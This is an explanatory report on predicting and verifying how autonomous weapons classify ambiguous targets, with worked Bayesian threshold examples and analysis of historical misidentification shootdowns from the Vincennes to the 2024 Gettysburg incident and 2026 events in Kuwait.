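# Predicting and verifying how autonomous weapons classify ambiguous targets, and the risk of misperception between nuclear-armed states

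## What has to be predicted and what has to be verified

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, identifies, selects and engages targets itself. Before it can attack, its software has to classify what the sensors have detected, which means assigning it to a category such as hostile aircraft, friendly aircraft, civilian aircraft, decoy or unknown. Sensor data often fit more than one category. For example, a fast contact descending towards a warship may be a strike aircraft or an airliner approaching a nearby airport. A signal is ambiguous if it fits two or more categories given everything the system can observe.

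Someone relying on an autonomous weapon wants to know how often it will classify targets correctly, which testing can estimate, and also to predict what it will do with the particular contact on the screen. A weapon with an excellent test record can still surprise its own crew. If it unexpectedly fires a missile at a nuclear-armed rival's aircraft, the rival's government also has to work out what happened, with far less information than the crew has. States have no agreed rules for these weapons. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that a conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave a group of governmental experts two more years to work on an instrument and left open whether it will be binding.

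### From detection to engagement

A ground-based air defence battery, for example, may have a radar that sends out a pulse and receives its echo. An echo that returns after one millisecond comes from an object about 150 km away, since the pulse travels at the speed of light and has to go there and back. A shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. The receiver also picks up noise and echoes from birds, rain and waves, so the software counts an echo as a detection only when it rises above a set level. With a camera, the software similarly marks out a patch of pixels that differs from the background.

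A single detection gives little more than a position. Tracking software joins successive detections into a path and uses it to calculate course, speed and rate of climb. Joining detections can introduce new errors. For example, when two aircraft cross, the software may swap their tracks, and a label that was correct for one aircraft is then applied to the other.

Classification comes next, and after it selection, in which the software picks from the tracks that count as targets the one to attack. Engagement is the use of force itself. A person can have a part in any of these steps:

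| Step | What the machine does | What a person may do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Separates echoes or shapes from the background | Set the sensitivity, point the sensor, switch it off |
| Tracking | Joins detections into a path | Merge, split or drop tracks by hand |
| Classification | Assigns a category | Enter or overrule the label, add flight plans or radio reports |
| Selection | Picks among the tracks that count as targets | Limit the area, period and target types beforehand, or choose the target |
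| Engagement | Releases the weapon | Approve each shot, or watch and stop it |

If a person has to approve every shot (a "human in the loop"), the classifier's output is only advice. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) compares an object identifier used this way with the same identifier inside an autonomous weapon. The software and its error rate are identical, but a wrong label in the advisory role has no further effect until a human chooses what to do about it, while inside the weapon it can lead directly to a mistaken engagement.

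Supervision, or a "human on the loop", lies between these arrangements, with the weapon proceeding unless someone stops it. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a paper for the Geneva talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote that a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so. Time is often scarce. For example, an object that radar detects at 30 km and that closes at one kilometre a second arrives in half a minute.

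Much of the control therefore has to come earlier. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes three places for control: the weapon's parameters, the environment in which people use it, and the interaction between human and machine during use. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, add that control runs through a chain of political leaders, developers, commanders and operators, and often begins long before an attack. They also advise treating the weapon as a "system of systems", in which sensors, actuators and control interfaces matter as well as the algorithm. This is right for classification, because even a good classifier will give a confident label to the wrong aircraft if it receives a swapped track.

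### Rules, learned classifiers and thresholds

Some autonomous weapons use a rule-based classifier instead of AI. The classifier applies conditions that engineers wrote, such as labelling a contact hostile if it flies faster than 700 km/h, below 3,000 metres and towards the defended site, and returns no valid transponder reply. A transponder is a radio that answers an interrogating signal with a code, and military aircraft carry a secure version for telling friend from foe. A valid secure reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken and civilian aircraft cannot give the secure reply.

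A learned classifier has no such list. Engineers feed thousands of labelled examples to a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical weights, and a training procedure changes the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and generally nobody can work it out by inspecting the weights. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), small changes in the input to such models can produce chaotic changes in the output, and typically no formal theory guarantees their behaviour. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises existing treaties and principles for not separating conventional autonomous weapons from AI-powered ones, although AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions.

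Either kind of classifier usually turns data into a label by way of a score. A learned classifier gives each category a number, often between 0 and 1; a rule-based one may add up points for speed, height and missing replies. The label "hostile" follows if the score passes a threshold that people chose. (Whether a score of 0.8 really corresponds to an 80% chance is a separate matter, calibration.)

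The logic behind a good score is Bayes' rule. Write *x* for everything the sensors have measured. Then

odds of hostile after seeing *x* = odds before × P(*x* | hostile) / P(*x* | civilian).

The fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better the data fit one category than the other. In an invented example, 60% of hostile approaches and 30% of civilian flights look like *x*, so the likelihood ratio is 2. If civilian flights outnumber hostile ones by 50 to 1, the odds that a contact is hostile after seeing *x* are 2 to 50, or a chance of about 4%. During an air raid with one hostile aircraft for each civilian one, the same measurements give odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. The right label for a signal therefore depends partly on the mix of aircraft in the sky, and a classifier built on peacetime proportions has a peacetime mix built into it, whether or not its users know it.

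A classifier can label something that is not a valid target as a target (a false alarm) or fail to label a real target as one (a miss). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. For example, a classifier might label 90% of hostile aircraft and 10% of civilian aircraft as hostile at a threshold of 0.5, but 70% and 1% at a threshold of 0.9. On a day with 500 civilian flights and five hostile ones, the lower threshold would produce, on average, 50 false alarms and 0.5 misses, while the higher one would produce 5 false alarms and 1.5 misses. As long as the scores of the two categories overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors.

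### Where the ambiguity comes from

Sometimes there is too little information to classify an object because it is far away, the weather is bad, or the track is only four seconds old. The solution is to keep looking. If each new look at a hostile aircraft is independent of the others and has a likelihood ratio of 2, ten looks have a combined ratio of about 1,000, which raises the odds that the aircraft is hostile from 1 to 50 to roughly 20 to 1. But this takes time, and the looks help this much only if they are independent. Ten radar sweeps through the same rainstorm may provide little more information than one.

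Other categories do look alike. The US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is a modified Boeing 737, and in a track of speed, height and course it can pass for an airliner. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, meaning that either aircraft would be about equally likely to produce the track, so a longer look or a stricter threshold doesn't help distinguish them. That takes a different kind of information, such as a flight plan, a radio call or a picture of the markings. If the weapon has no access to such information, a better classifier won't resolve the ambiguity.

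Deception is worse than either, since an opponent chooses what the sensors receive. A decoy that returns the echo of a bomber gives a high likelihood ratio in favour of the wrong answer, and more looks only strengthen it. *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*, a post on the Law in Action blog, points out that pedestrians have no reason to fool a self-driving car, whereas soldiers work hard at camouflage and concealment. Nearly all the civilian evidence on image recognition therefore calls for caution, because it comes from settings where nobody is trying to disguise the objects. The ICRC likewise considers that machine learning's vulnerability to spoofing makes every other problem of predictability worse.

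A classifier can also make errors when the signal itself is not ambiguous. Spazian and colleagues list the most common data problems of autonomous systems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between development and deployment data. The last of these, distribution shift, can cause a classifier to mislabel an object that any soldier would recognise at once. Law in Action gives the example of a weapon trained on images of Russian uniforms that then encounters Chinese ones. As the ICRC puts it, machines do not see as humans do, and they make mistakes that a human never would. An operator therefore cannot assume that a target that is clear on the screen is easy for the classifier to identify.

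### Reliability, predictability and understandability

Reliability is how often the system classifies a target correctly under stated conditions. Predictability is how well a given person can say beforehand what the system will do in a given case, whether or not it will be right. A system can have either property without the other. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary drawn from a survey of experts, explains briefly that a failure can itself be predictable.

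Suppose one classifier follows the transponder rule and is right for 97 contacts in 100. All its errors are aircraft with dead transponders, which it always labels hostile. A second classifier, a neural network, is right for 99 in 100, but nobody has found a pattern in its errors. The network is more reliable, but a commander who knows about the transponder rule can remove most of the first classifier's danger by ordering crews to check silent contacts by radio before they let the battery fire. With the network, the commander can only have crews check every contact or trust every label. Which weapon is safer therefore depends on whether its users can act on what they know about it.

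High average accuracy can hide poor predictability in exactly the cases where a forecast would be useful. If the network is right 99 times in 100, an operator can predict its output for easy contacts by assuming it will classify them correctly. This fails for ambiguous contacts because the operator does not know their true category, so expecting a correct answer does not tell the operator which answer the network will give.

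ICRC further divides predictability into a narrow sense, knowing the process by which the system works, and a broad sense, knowing the outcome that will result. The mechanism of a pressure mine, for example, is fully known, but nobody can say who will step on it or when. All autonomous weapons are unpredictable to a degree in the broad sense because their surroundings trigger them, and machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense. To reduce unpredictability in the broad sense, ICRC proposes restricting the task, area, duration and environment, but it concedes that this works only to some extent. Its analysis drew on civilian robots, autopilots and self-driving cars, so it identifies a problem for weapons but does not measure how large it is.

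A system is understandable if people can tell why it behaves as it does. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), which did much to popularize the terms "predictability" and "understandability" in the disarmament debate, says that an AI system should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. A crew may learn from long experience to predict how a network handles certain contacts without understanding why. Their predictions hold for contacts like those they have seen, but they can't tell from experience alone which new contacts are too different.

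Holland Michel's main point is that predictability and understandability do not belong to the machine alone. As Spazian and colleagues summarise his findings, the two properties are not static and have no universal measure. Both depend on the people who deal with the system, their capacity to understand it, and the environment. A designer may be able to predict a classifier that a conscript finds opaque, and the same classifier may be predictable over an empty sea but not over a crowded strait. His study considers both properties before, during and after use. Testers need them beforehand and operators need them during use. Afterwards, investigators have to establish why the system behaved as it did and whether its users could reasonably have expected it. *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI* (2020) outlines his recommendations, which include a common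 vocabulary and standard metrics for grading both properties. This suggests that neither the vocabulary nor the metrics existed at the time.

In *Known Unknowns*, a study of data problems, Holland Michel (2021) warns that performance in use will not always match performance in tests, and that some failures are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. UNIDIR's announcement of the study quotes him as saying that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This seems too strong as a claim about all autonomous systems. The failures of a transponder rule are not hard to list, even if nobody knows when one will occur. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat predictability as a spectrum and doubt that real weapons will sit at either end. They also note that hardware and software limit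 what a system can do. A battery whose missiles reach 40 km, for example, cannot hit an aircraft at 100 km, however it classifies that aircraft. An analyst can therefore often foresee the worst a system could do without being able to predict what it will do next.

### Who needs the prediction

Engineers separate verification from validation. Verification, in their narrow sense, means checking whether the system meets its specification, for example whether it correctly labels at least 99% of the airliners in an agreed set of radar tracks. Validation means checking whether the system is fit for its use, which includes checking whether those tracks resemble the ones it will encounter. A classifier can pass verification and fail validation if, for example, the specification left out turboprops or jamming. Policy debates need a wider sense of verification that covers both, namely gathering evidence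 that classification meets a stated requirement under stated conditions.

A tester can check every branch of a short list of written rules. Because a learned classifier has no such branches, testers run it on sample inputs and infer how it will handle the rest. They cannot test every input, since even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10 to the power of 24,000 different forms. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) cites the conclusion of the *Summer Study on Autonomy*, a review for the US Department of Defense, that conventional testing capabilities were "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". That conclusion is several years old, but UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still lists data quality as a source of unpredictable outcomes and the "black box" as a technological problem.

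A tester has the system and the time and means to run thousands of cases, but the test set does not include the conditions of the next war. The tester therefore predicts rates of correct classification. An operator has to judge a single contact, in perhaps half a minute, from a display that shows a label and possibly a score. Even if the system classifies 99% of contacts correctly, the operator cannot tell from that rate whether this contact is one of the errors. The operator needs a prediction for that contact, early enough to stop the weapon.

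The rival state has neither the system nor its test records. Before a crisis, its air force wants to know how close a patrol can fly to the battery without drawing fire. If the battery shoots down an aircraft, the rival's leaders must judge whether someone ordered the attack, whether the classifier mistook the aircraft for something else, and whether the next patrol will also be fired on, and even the battery's own crew may be unable to answer these questions.

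## How past misidentifications happened

Military investigators have examined several cases in which a ship, a battery or a pilot fired on the wrong aircraft. These cases are useful because investigators had recorded data and the crews' accounts, and could trace how a signal ended up with the wrong label. They are not a record of autonomous weapons failing, because people fired in most of them and could have intervened in nearly all. The cases also cannot show how often errors happen, because nobody convenes an inquiry when a crew checks again and holds fire.

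### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it fired two missiles at an Airbus that had left Bandar Abbas a few minutes earlier. All 290 people aboard the plane died. The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's automated air defence system, which combines radar tracking, displays and missile control. A naval analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the people watching the display thought they saw an F-14 fighter descending to attack their ship.

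The ship's own recordings contradicted the crew's reports that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's 1988 investigation, found that it had been climbing through about 12,000 feet at some 380 knots, in a civil air corridor, transmitting a civilian transponder code. One operator had also reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had probably left his equipment set to accept replies from around Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used, while the Airbus flew on. If so, the code was genuine but came from another aircraft, and the effect was much like a swapped track.

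The captain decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing that the contact might be a threat. No one answered the ship's radio warnings. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and attributed the error to stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data. After someone had said "F-14", people interpreted the numbers to fit that identification. The large screens showed no altitude. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the report as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked the Navy to consider displaying whether a contact was climbing or descending. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides judged the same contact to be no threat.

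### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, a US ground-based air defence system, classifies the objects it tracks largely by how they move. In automatic mode, it can launch missiles without a further human command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 23 March when a battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They interrogated the aircraft, received no reply and fired in self-defence. A British board of inquiry, reporting in 2004, blamed a combination of factors. Engineers had written the classification rule to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so it was broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The aircraft's transponder had probably failed. The crew's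 training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and taught them little about spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment had not arrived, which cut them off from their headquarters and from other units' view of the sky. (The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that it chose its own targets.) The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

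On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a headquarters had ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend them to fire. The system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as it could. This case comes closest of those here to an autonomous weapon because, on this account, people had chosen the mode but nobody decided to fire at that target.

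A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the identification equipment and the weak connections between batteries and other units. It also thought that a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. (Experiments on automation bias have since measured that trust directly.)

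Patriot's error rate per friendly sortie was very low, but friendly sorties so outnumbered enemy missiles that mistakes made up a large share of its engagements. The task force reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and that Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. On these figures, two of its eleven engagements, or 18%, were mistakes.

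### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its air defences then waited for the US to strike back. Later that morning, a short-range missile unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from the city's main airport, killing all 176 people aboard.

In its 2021 final report, Iran's civil aviation authority traced the error to the radar's alignment. The crew had moved the unit without correcting its reference to north, so every bearing was off by 107 degrees. An airliner leaving on a normal route therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report the contact to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He then fired without the required permission, and fired again about half a minute later. A senior Iranian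 commander had said soon after the shootdown that the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile and had about ten seconds to decide.

The radar could detect and track normally, but it was measuring bearings from the wrong starting point, so every additional sweep would have confirmed the false course. The alignment error did not affect height, however, and a steady climb is odd behaviour for a cruise missile near its target. A Canadian government forensic team, which also reported in 2021, found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. It held more senior Iranian officials responsible as well, for leaving the airspace open to airliners while their air defences were on alert and for poor command and control.

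### USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

In December 2025, the US Navy published an investigation of its most recent misidentification. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser was helping to defend the carrier in the Red Sea against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. One jet went down after its crew ejected, and the other missile missed by one or two aircraft lengths. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

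Gettysburg's crew had good reason to expect missiles. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and more drones were reported in the air, according to a Navy summary in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The returning jets first appeared on Gettysburg's displays as "unknown". The crew then identified the first one as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to the investigation findings reported in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

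Several sources that could have corrected this label were failing at once. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which interrogates transponders, had intermittent faults, including out-of-date returns and replies that did not match the radar picture. Link 16, a data link over which friendly aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening and had performed badly for weeks. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements so that a helicopter could land, and the carrier's airborne radar aircraft also had radar problems. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a shift change brought in operators who did not know about the IFF fault, although "multiple data points" should still have shown them the jets were friendly. Observers on the cruiser also believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

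The mistaken belief that IFF was working was especially harmful because the lack of a reply is evidence of a missile only if the equipment works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a friendly jet answers 98 of 100 interrogations when everything works, and that a missile never answers. A missile is then 50 times as likely as a friendly jet to give no reply. If there is one missile in the area for every ten friendly jets, a contact that doesn't reply has an 83% chance of being a missile. But if the ship's interrogator has failed, neither jets nor missiles appear to reply, and the chance is only 9%. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will still conclude that the contact is probably a missile. If it also believes that every friendly jet has landed, it has no reason to think the contact might be friendly.

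The shots came within about a minute of each other. Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, although he had little grasp of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. According to Task & Purpose, they also found that action at several levels could have prevented the incident. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy cited too little integrated training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected the fleet "across the board". The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

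The strike group was also slow to stop the engagement. A staff lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the group had taken for a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the officer on watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Much less is certain about the loss of three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, on the third day of the US war with Iran. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down the jets during active combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. It said that all six crew members had ejected safely, Kuwait had acknowledged the incident, and the cause was under investigation.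 It did not say what weapon was used, what the sensors showed or how the jets were classified.

Press reports fill some of these gaps from unnamed sources. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the episode who said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The Wall Street Journal had reported the same, based on three people familiar with initial accounts, although TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* could not independently confirm it. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relayed a US official's claim that a single pilot had launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. But Iran claimed to have shot down the jets. It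 is still unclear whether the F-15Es' transponders were on.

Unauthenticated video suggests that the Kuwaiti pilot fired at close range, probably with a heat-seeking missile. If so, the pilot could see the aircraft, and more sensor data might not have helped. In TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), a former F/A-18 pilot said that a ground controller might have directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft and the pilot might have "seen what he wanted to see", but he thought even this bordered on implausible. But in 1994 two US F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by eye over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people.

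The day before the F-15Es were shot down, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. An Army review obtained by the Associated Press found that radar never detected the drone, so nobody had a signal to misclassify, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Missing a drone one day may make pilots and controllers quicker to fire the next, but no published inquiry has established that this happened in Kuwait. No final report on the shootdowns appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, which includes losses reported in September 2026, still relies on CENTCOM's March statement.

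### The drone at Tower 22

Forces can also mistake an enemy for a friend. On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three US soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. The next day, citing two unnamed officials, Baldor and Madhani (2024) reported in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* that US forces might have confused it with an American drone returning to the base at the same time. Within about a week, however, the Washington Post reported the military's initial assessment that US forces had probably not detected the low-flying drone at all (article reproduced by UAS Vision). The base also had no weapon that could shoot drones down, only electronic systems to disable or divert them.

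The Army's full investigation supported neither account. An unknown object appeared on the operations centre's screen at about 5:31 in the morning, as Stars and Stripes (2025) reported, but the watch team and its camera were following the American drone as it landed. The explosion came at 5:35. About 90 minutes earlier, the team had received a warning that militias were discussing an attack, and the base's second-in-command had told them to "stay vigilant", according to Iran Times. Investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft", as quoted by Ammon News. The team therefore never classified the attacking drone as friendly. They left it as "unknown" and did not assess it further, and the American drone contributed to this failure by distracting them.

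The radar warning before the attack on Pearl Harbor fits the description better. On 7 December 1941, US radar operators in Hawaii detected a large formation approaching from the north. The officer who took their report assumed it was a flight of American bombers due that morning and told them not to worry about it. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor. Like the captain of the Gettysburg, the officer took the contact for something he expected. The radar at the time could not show whether the aircraft were American.

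### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the sensors showed | Label or belief | Who fired | Time to decide | What the inquiry blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Climbing aircraft with a civilian code; a military code probably from another aircraft | Crew: F-14 descending to attack | Captain ordered it | About 3 min 40 s | Stress, task fixation, distorted reading of data |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Descending aircraft, no transponder reply | Software: anti-radiation missile; crew agreed | Patriot crew | About 1 min | Broad rule, training, missing communications, probable transponder fault |
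| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | A track that the system took for a ballistic missile | Software: ballistic missile | Automatic launch, by Scharre's account | No separate decision, by Scharre's account | Poor identification and connections, excessive reliance on automation (review of Patriot as a whole) |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Climbing aircraft with a bearing 107 degrees out | Operator: cruise missile | Operator, without permission | About 10 s, according to an Iranian commander | Misaligned radar, failed message, breach of procedure |
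| Gettysburg, 2024 | Returning jets; faulty IFF and data link | Crew: unknown, then cruise missile | Captain decided | Two shots within about a minute | Captain's decision, training, backup, faulty equipment |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Kuwaiti forces; a fighter pilot, according to unnamed sources | Not established | No final inquiry public |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Unknown object approaching from the south | None; it stayed "unknown" | Nobody | About 4 min | Failure to interrogate or assess |

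### What would change if the weapon decided alone

Autonomous software would reduce some of these causes. The Vincennes's computers had recorded the Airbus's climb correctly, and software that used those numbers would not have turned a climb into a descent because someone had mentioned an F-14. Software also would not have stopped monitoring the southern approach to Tower 22 because a friendly drone was landing. It could also be set not to fire without permission when the link to headquarters is down, which is the rule that the Iranian operator broke. But a commander who expects the enemy to jam that link may choose the opposite setting, and the weapon would then fire in the same situation in which the operator shot down flight 752.

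Automation would help less than this suggests, because software can also receive false evidence. A program would have treated the military code received aboard the Vincennes as evidence of a fighter, just as the crew did. In the two Patriot shootdowns, the software itself misclassified the aircraft. Without a crew, the Tornado would still have been classified as a missile, and nobody would have been there to question the rule behind that classification.

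Faulty inputs would remain a problem for both rule-based and learned classifiers, since a misaligned radar gives both the same false course. The remedy is to make the weapon check its equipment and change its conclusions when a check fails. A radar could compare its bearings with those of a fixed landmark, and a ship could regularly interrogate a known friendly aircraft and count the replies. If the replies stopped, the software would treat silence as almost no evidence, with a likelihood ratio near 1 instead of 50. But engineers have to think of each check beforehand, and they can get the checks wrong. The US Navy had used Aegis for decades, yet the system's IFF problem became clear only after a ship had fired on its own side's jets.

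Autonomy would make other causes of misidentification worse. People sometimes know things that their sensors do not record, such as that an airliner usually leaves Bandar Abbas at about this time or that an aircraft flying straight and level is not showing hostile intent. The captain of the Sides used this kind of judgment to assess Iran Air 655 correctly, although most people who had the same opportunity in the other cases failed to use it. A weapon deciding alone would not have that opportunity unless its designers had supplied the relevant information.

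Another danger is that software can repeat the same error. The former pilot who discussed the Kuwait shootdowns could imagine one accidental launch but not three: "Once, yes. Twice, no way. Thrice?" Three identical errors would be unsurprising from software. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of friendly jets. If its errors were independent, it would mislabel all three jets in a formation about once in a million times. But three jets of the same type flying past the same faulty sensor produce nearly the same data. If one fault causes all the errors, the chance of mislabeling all three is close to 1%, about 10,000 times higher. Every other battery running the same software could make the same mistake on the same day.

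Human supervision would help only if supervisors acted faster than they did in the Red Sea, where almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. If an autonomous weapon had fired two missiles at the same interval as Gettysburg, its supervisor would have had about a minute to save the second jet.

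## Setting the requirement: conditions, categories and tolerable error

An assessor cannot test an instruction such as "identify hostile aircraft reliably", because it leaves open which aircraft count as hostile, in what conditions, and how many mistakes are too many. A testable requirement for the air defence battery might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

> With the transponder interrogator working and rain no heavier than 10 mm an hour, the system labels at most 1 in 50,000 airliners within 40 km as hostile. It labels at least 95% of attacking aircraft of the listed types as hostile while its missiles can still reach them. In any other conditions it labels the contact "unknown", holds fire and alerts the operator.

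The categories need careful definition because a wrong boundary, like the one that put a descending Tornado among the anti-radiation missiles, creates errors that no sensor can correct. "Hostile aircraft" is also risky because it can mean an aircraft that belongs to the enemy or one that is attacking. In a war the two are often the same, but in a crisis a rival's fighter may fly close to the battery, armed and silent, with no orders to attack. Software would be correct to label it an enemy fighter, but shooting it down could still be a disaster.

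The requirement should state what happens to contacts labelled "unknown" and how soon, because a contact can stay "unknown" until it attacks, as one did at Tower 22. It should also limit how many contacts can be "unknown", since a weapon that gave every contact that label would avoid shooting down airliners but could not defend against attacks.

The operating conditions have to be measurable, such as "10 mm of rain an hour" rather than "bad weather". They also have to include the state of the equipment, as Gettysburg's faulty IFF showed. Enemy behaviour is the hardest condition to specify, because testers can list the decoys and jammers they know about but not those an opponent is holding back until a war starts.

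Each category should have its own error limits, because overall accuracy is almost useless when targets are rare. If 10 tracks in 10,000 are hostile, software that labels every track civilian is 99.9% accurate but misses all 10 hostile ones.

### The firing threshold

The requirement also has to set the minimum confidence needed for the weapon to fire. This minimum depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that a contact is a valid target, given all the sensor measurements. Let L_wrong be the extra harm from firing at a contact that is not a valid target, and L_miss the extra harm from not firing at one that is.

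If the weapon fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × L_wrong. If it holds fire, the expected loss is *p* × L_miss. Firing is better only when

(1 − *p*) × L_wrong < *p* × L_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose instead that a wrong engagement would kill 196 people on an airliner, while a miss would kill an average of four people at the base. If only lives count, a wrong engagement is 49 times as bad as a miss, and the threshold is 49/50, or 0.98.

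The calculation also works backwards, which helps in judging an existing weapon. If a battery's firing threshold is 0.9, that setting implies that a wrong engagement is only nine times as bad as a miss. Its commanders may never have discussed that ratio, and might reject it if they saw it.

Equivalently, the rule is to fire when the odds that the contact is a target exceed L_wrong / L_miss. This form shows how much evidence the weapon needs. When civilian flights outnumber hostile ones by 50 to 1, reaching odds of 49 to 1 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2,450. If each independent look doubles the odds, that takes twelve looks. During a raid with equal numbers of civilian and hostile flights, it takes six.

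The formula has several limits:

- It assumes that *p* is a true probability. If a classifier reports 0.98 for contacts that are targets only 90% of the time, firing has an expected loss of 4.9 (taking a miss as 1) and holding fire has an expected loss of 0.9. The weapon fires when it should not.
- It treats firing and holding as the only choices. While the weapon can still wait and look again, holding fire costs little, so the threshold should start higher and come down to the formula's value only at the last moment when a shot would work. The British board thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado.
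- It lumps together everything that is not a target. Suppose that firing at a decoy wastes a missile and costs 0.2, while firing at an airliner costs 49. A contact that is 90% likely to be hostile and 10% likely to be a decoy is worth firing at, since the expected loss is 0.02 against 0.9 for holding. If the other 10% is an airliner, the expected loss from firing is 4.9. A weapon that looks only at its score for "hostile" would treat the two contacts alike.

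Engineers can help estimate the losses that set the threshold, but the final values are not theirs to decide. A ship with a close-range gun behind its missiles, for example, loses less by holding the missiles back, so L_miss is smaller and the threshold higher. How much worse it is to shoot down a nuclear-armed rival's aircraft than to lose a radar station is a political judgement. If the answer is 10,000 times worse, the threshold is 0.9999, and it is doubtful that testing could show that contacts with that score are threats 99.99% of the time.

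### Why the same classifier does worse in peacetime

Suppose a classifier labels 99% of hostile tracks as hostile and also labels 1% of all other tracks as hostile. How far an operator should trust the label "hostile" depends on how many hostile tracks there are:

| Out of 10,000 tracks | 10 are hostile | 1,000 are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks labelled hostile | 9.9 | 990 |
| Other tracks labelled hostile | 99.9 | 90 |
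| Share of "hostile" labels that are right | 9% | 92% |
| False alarm rate at which 98% would be right | About 1 in 49,000 | About 1 in 450 |

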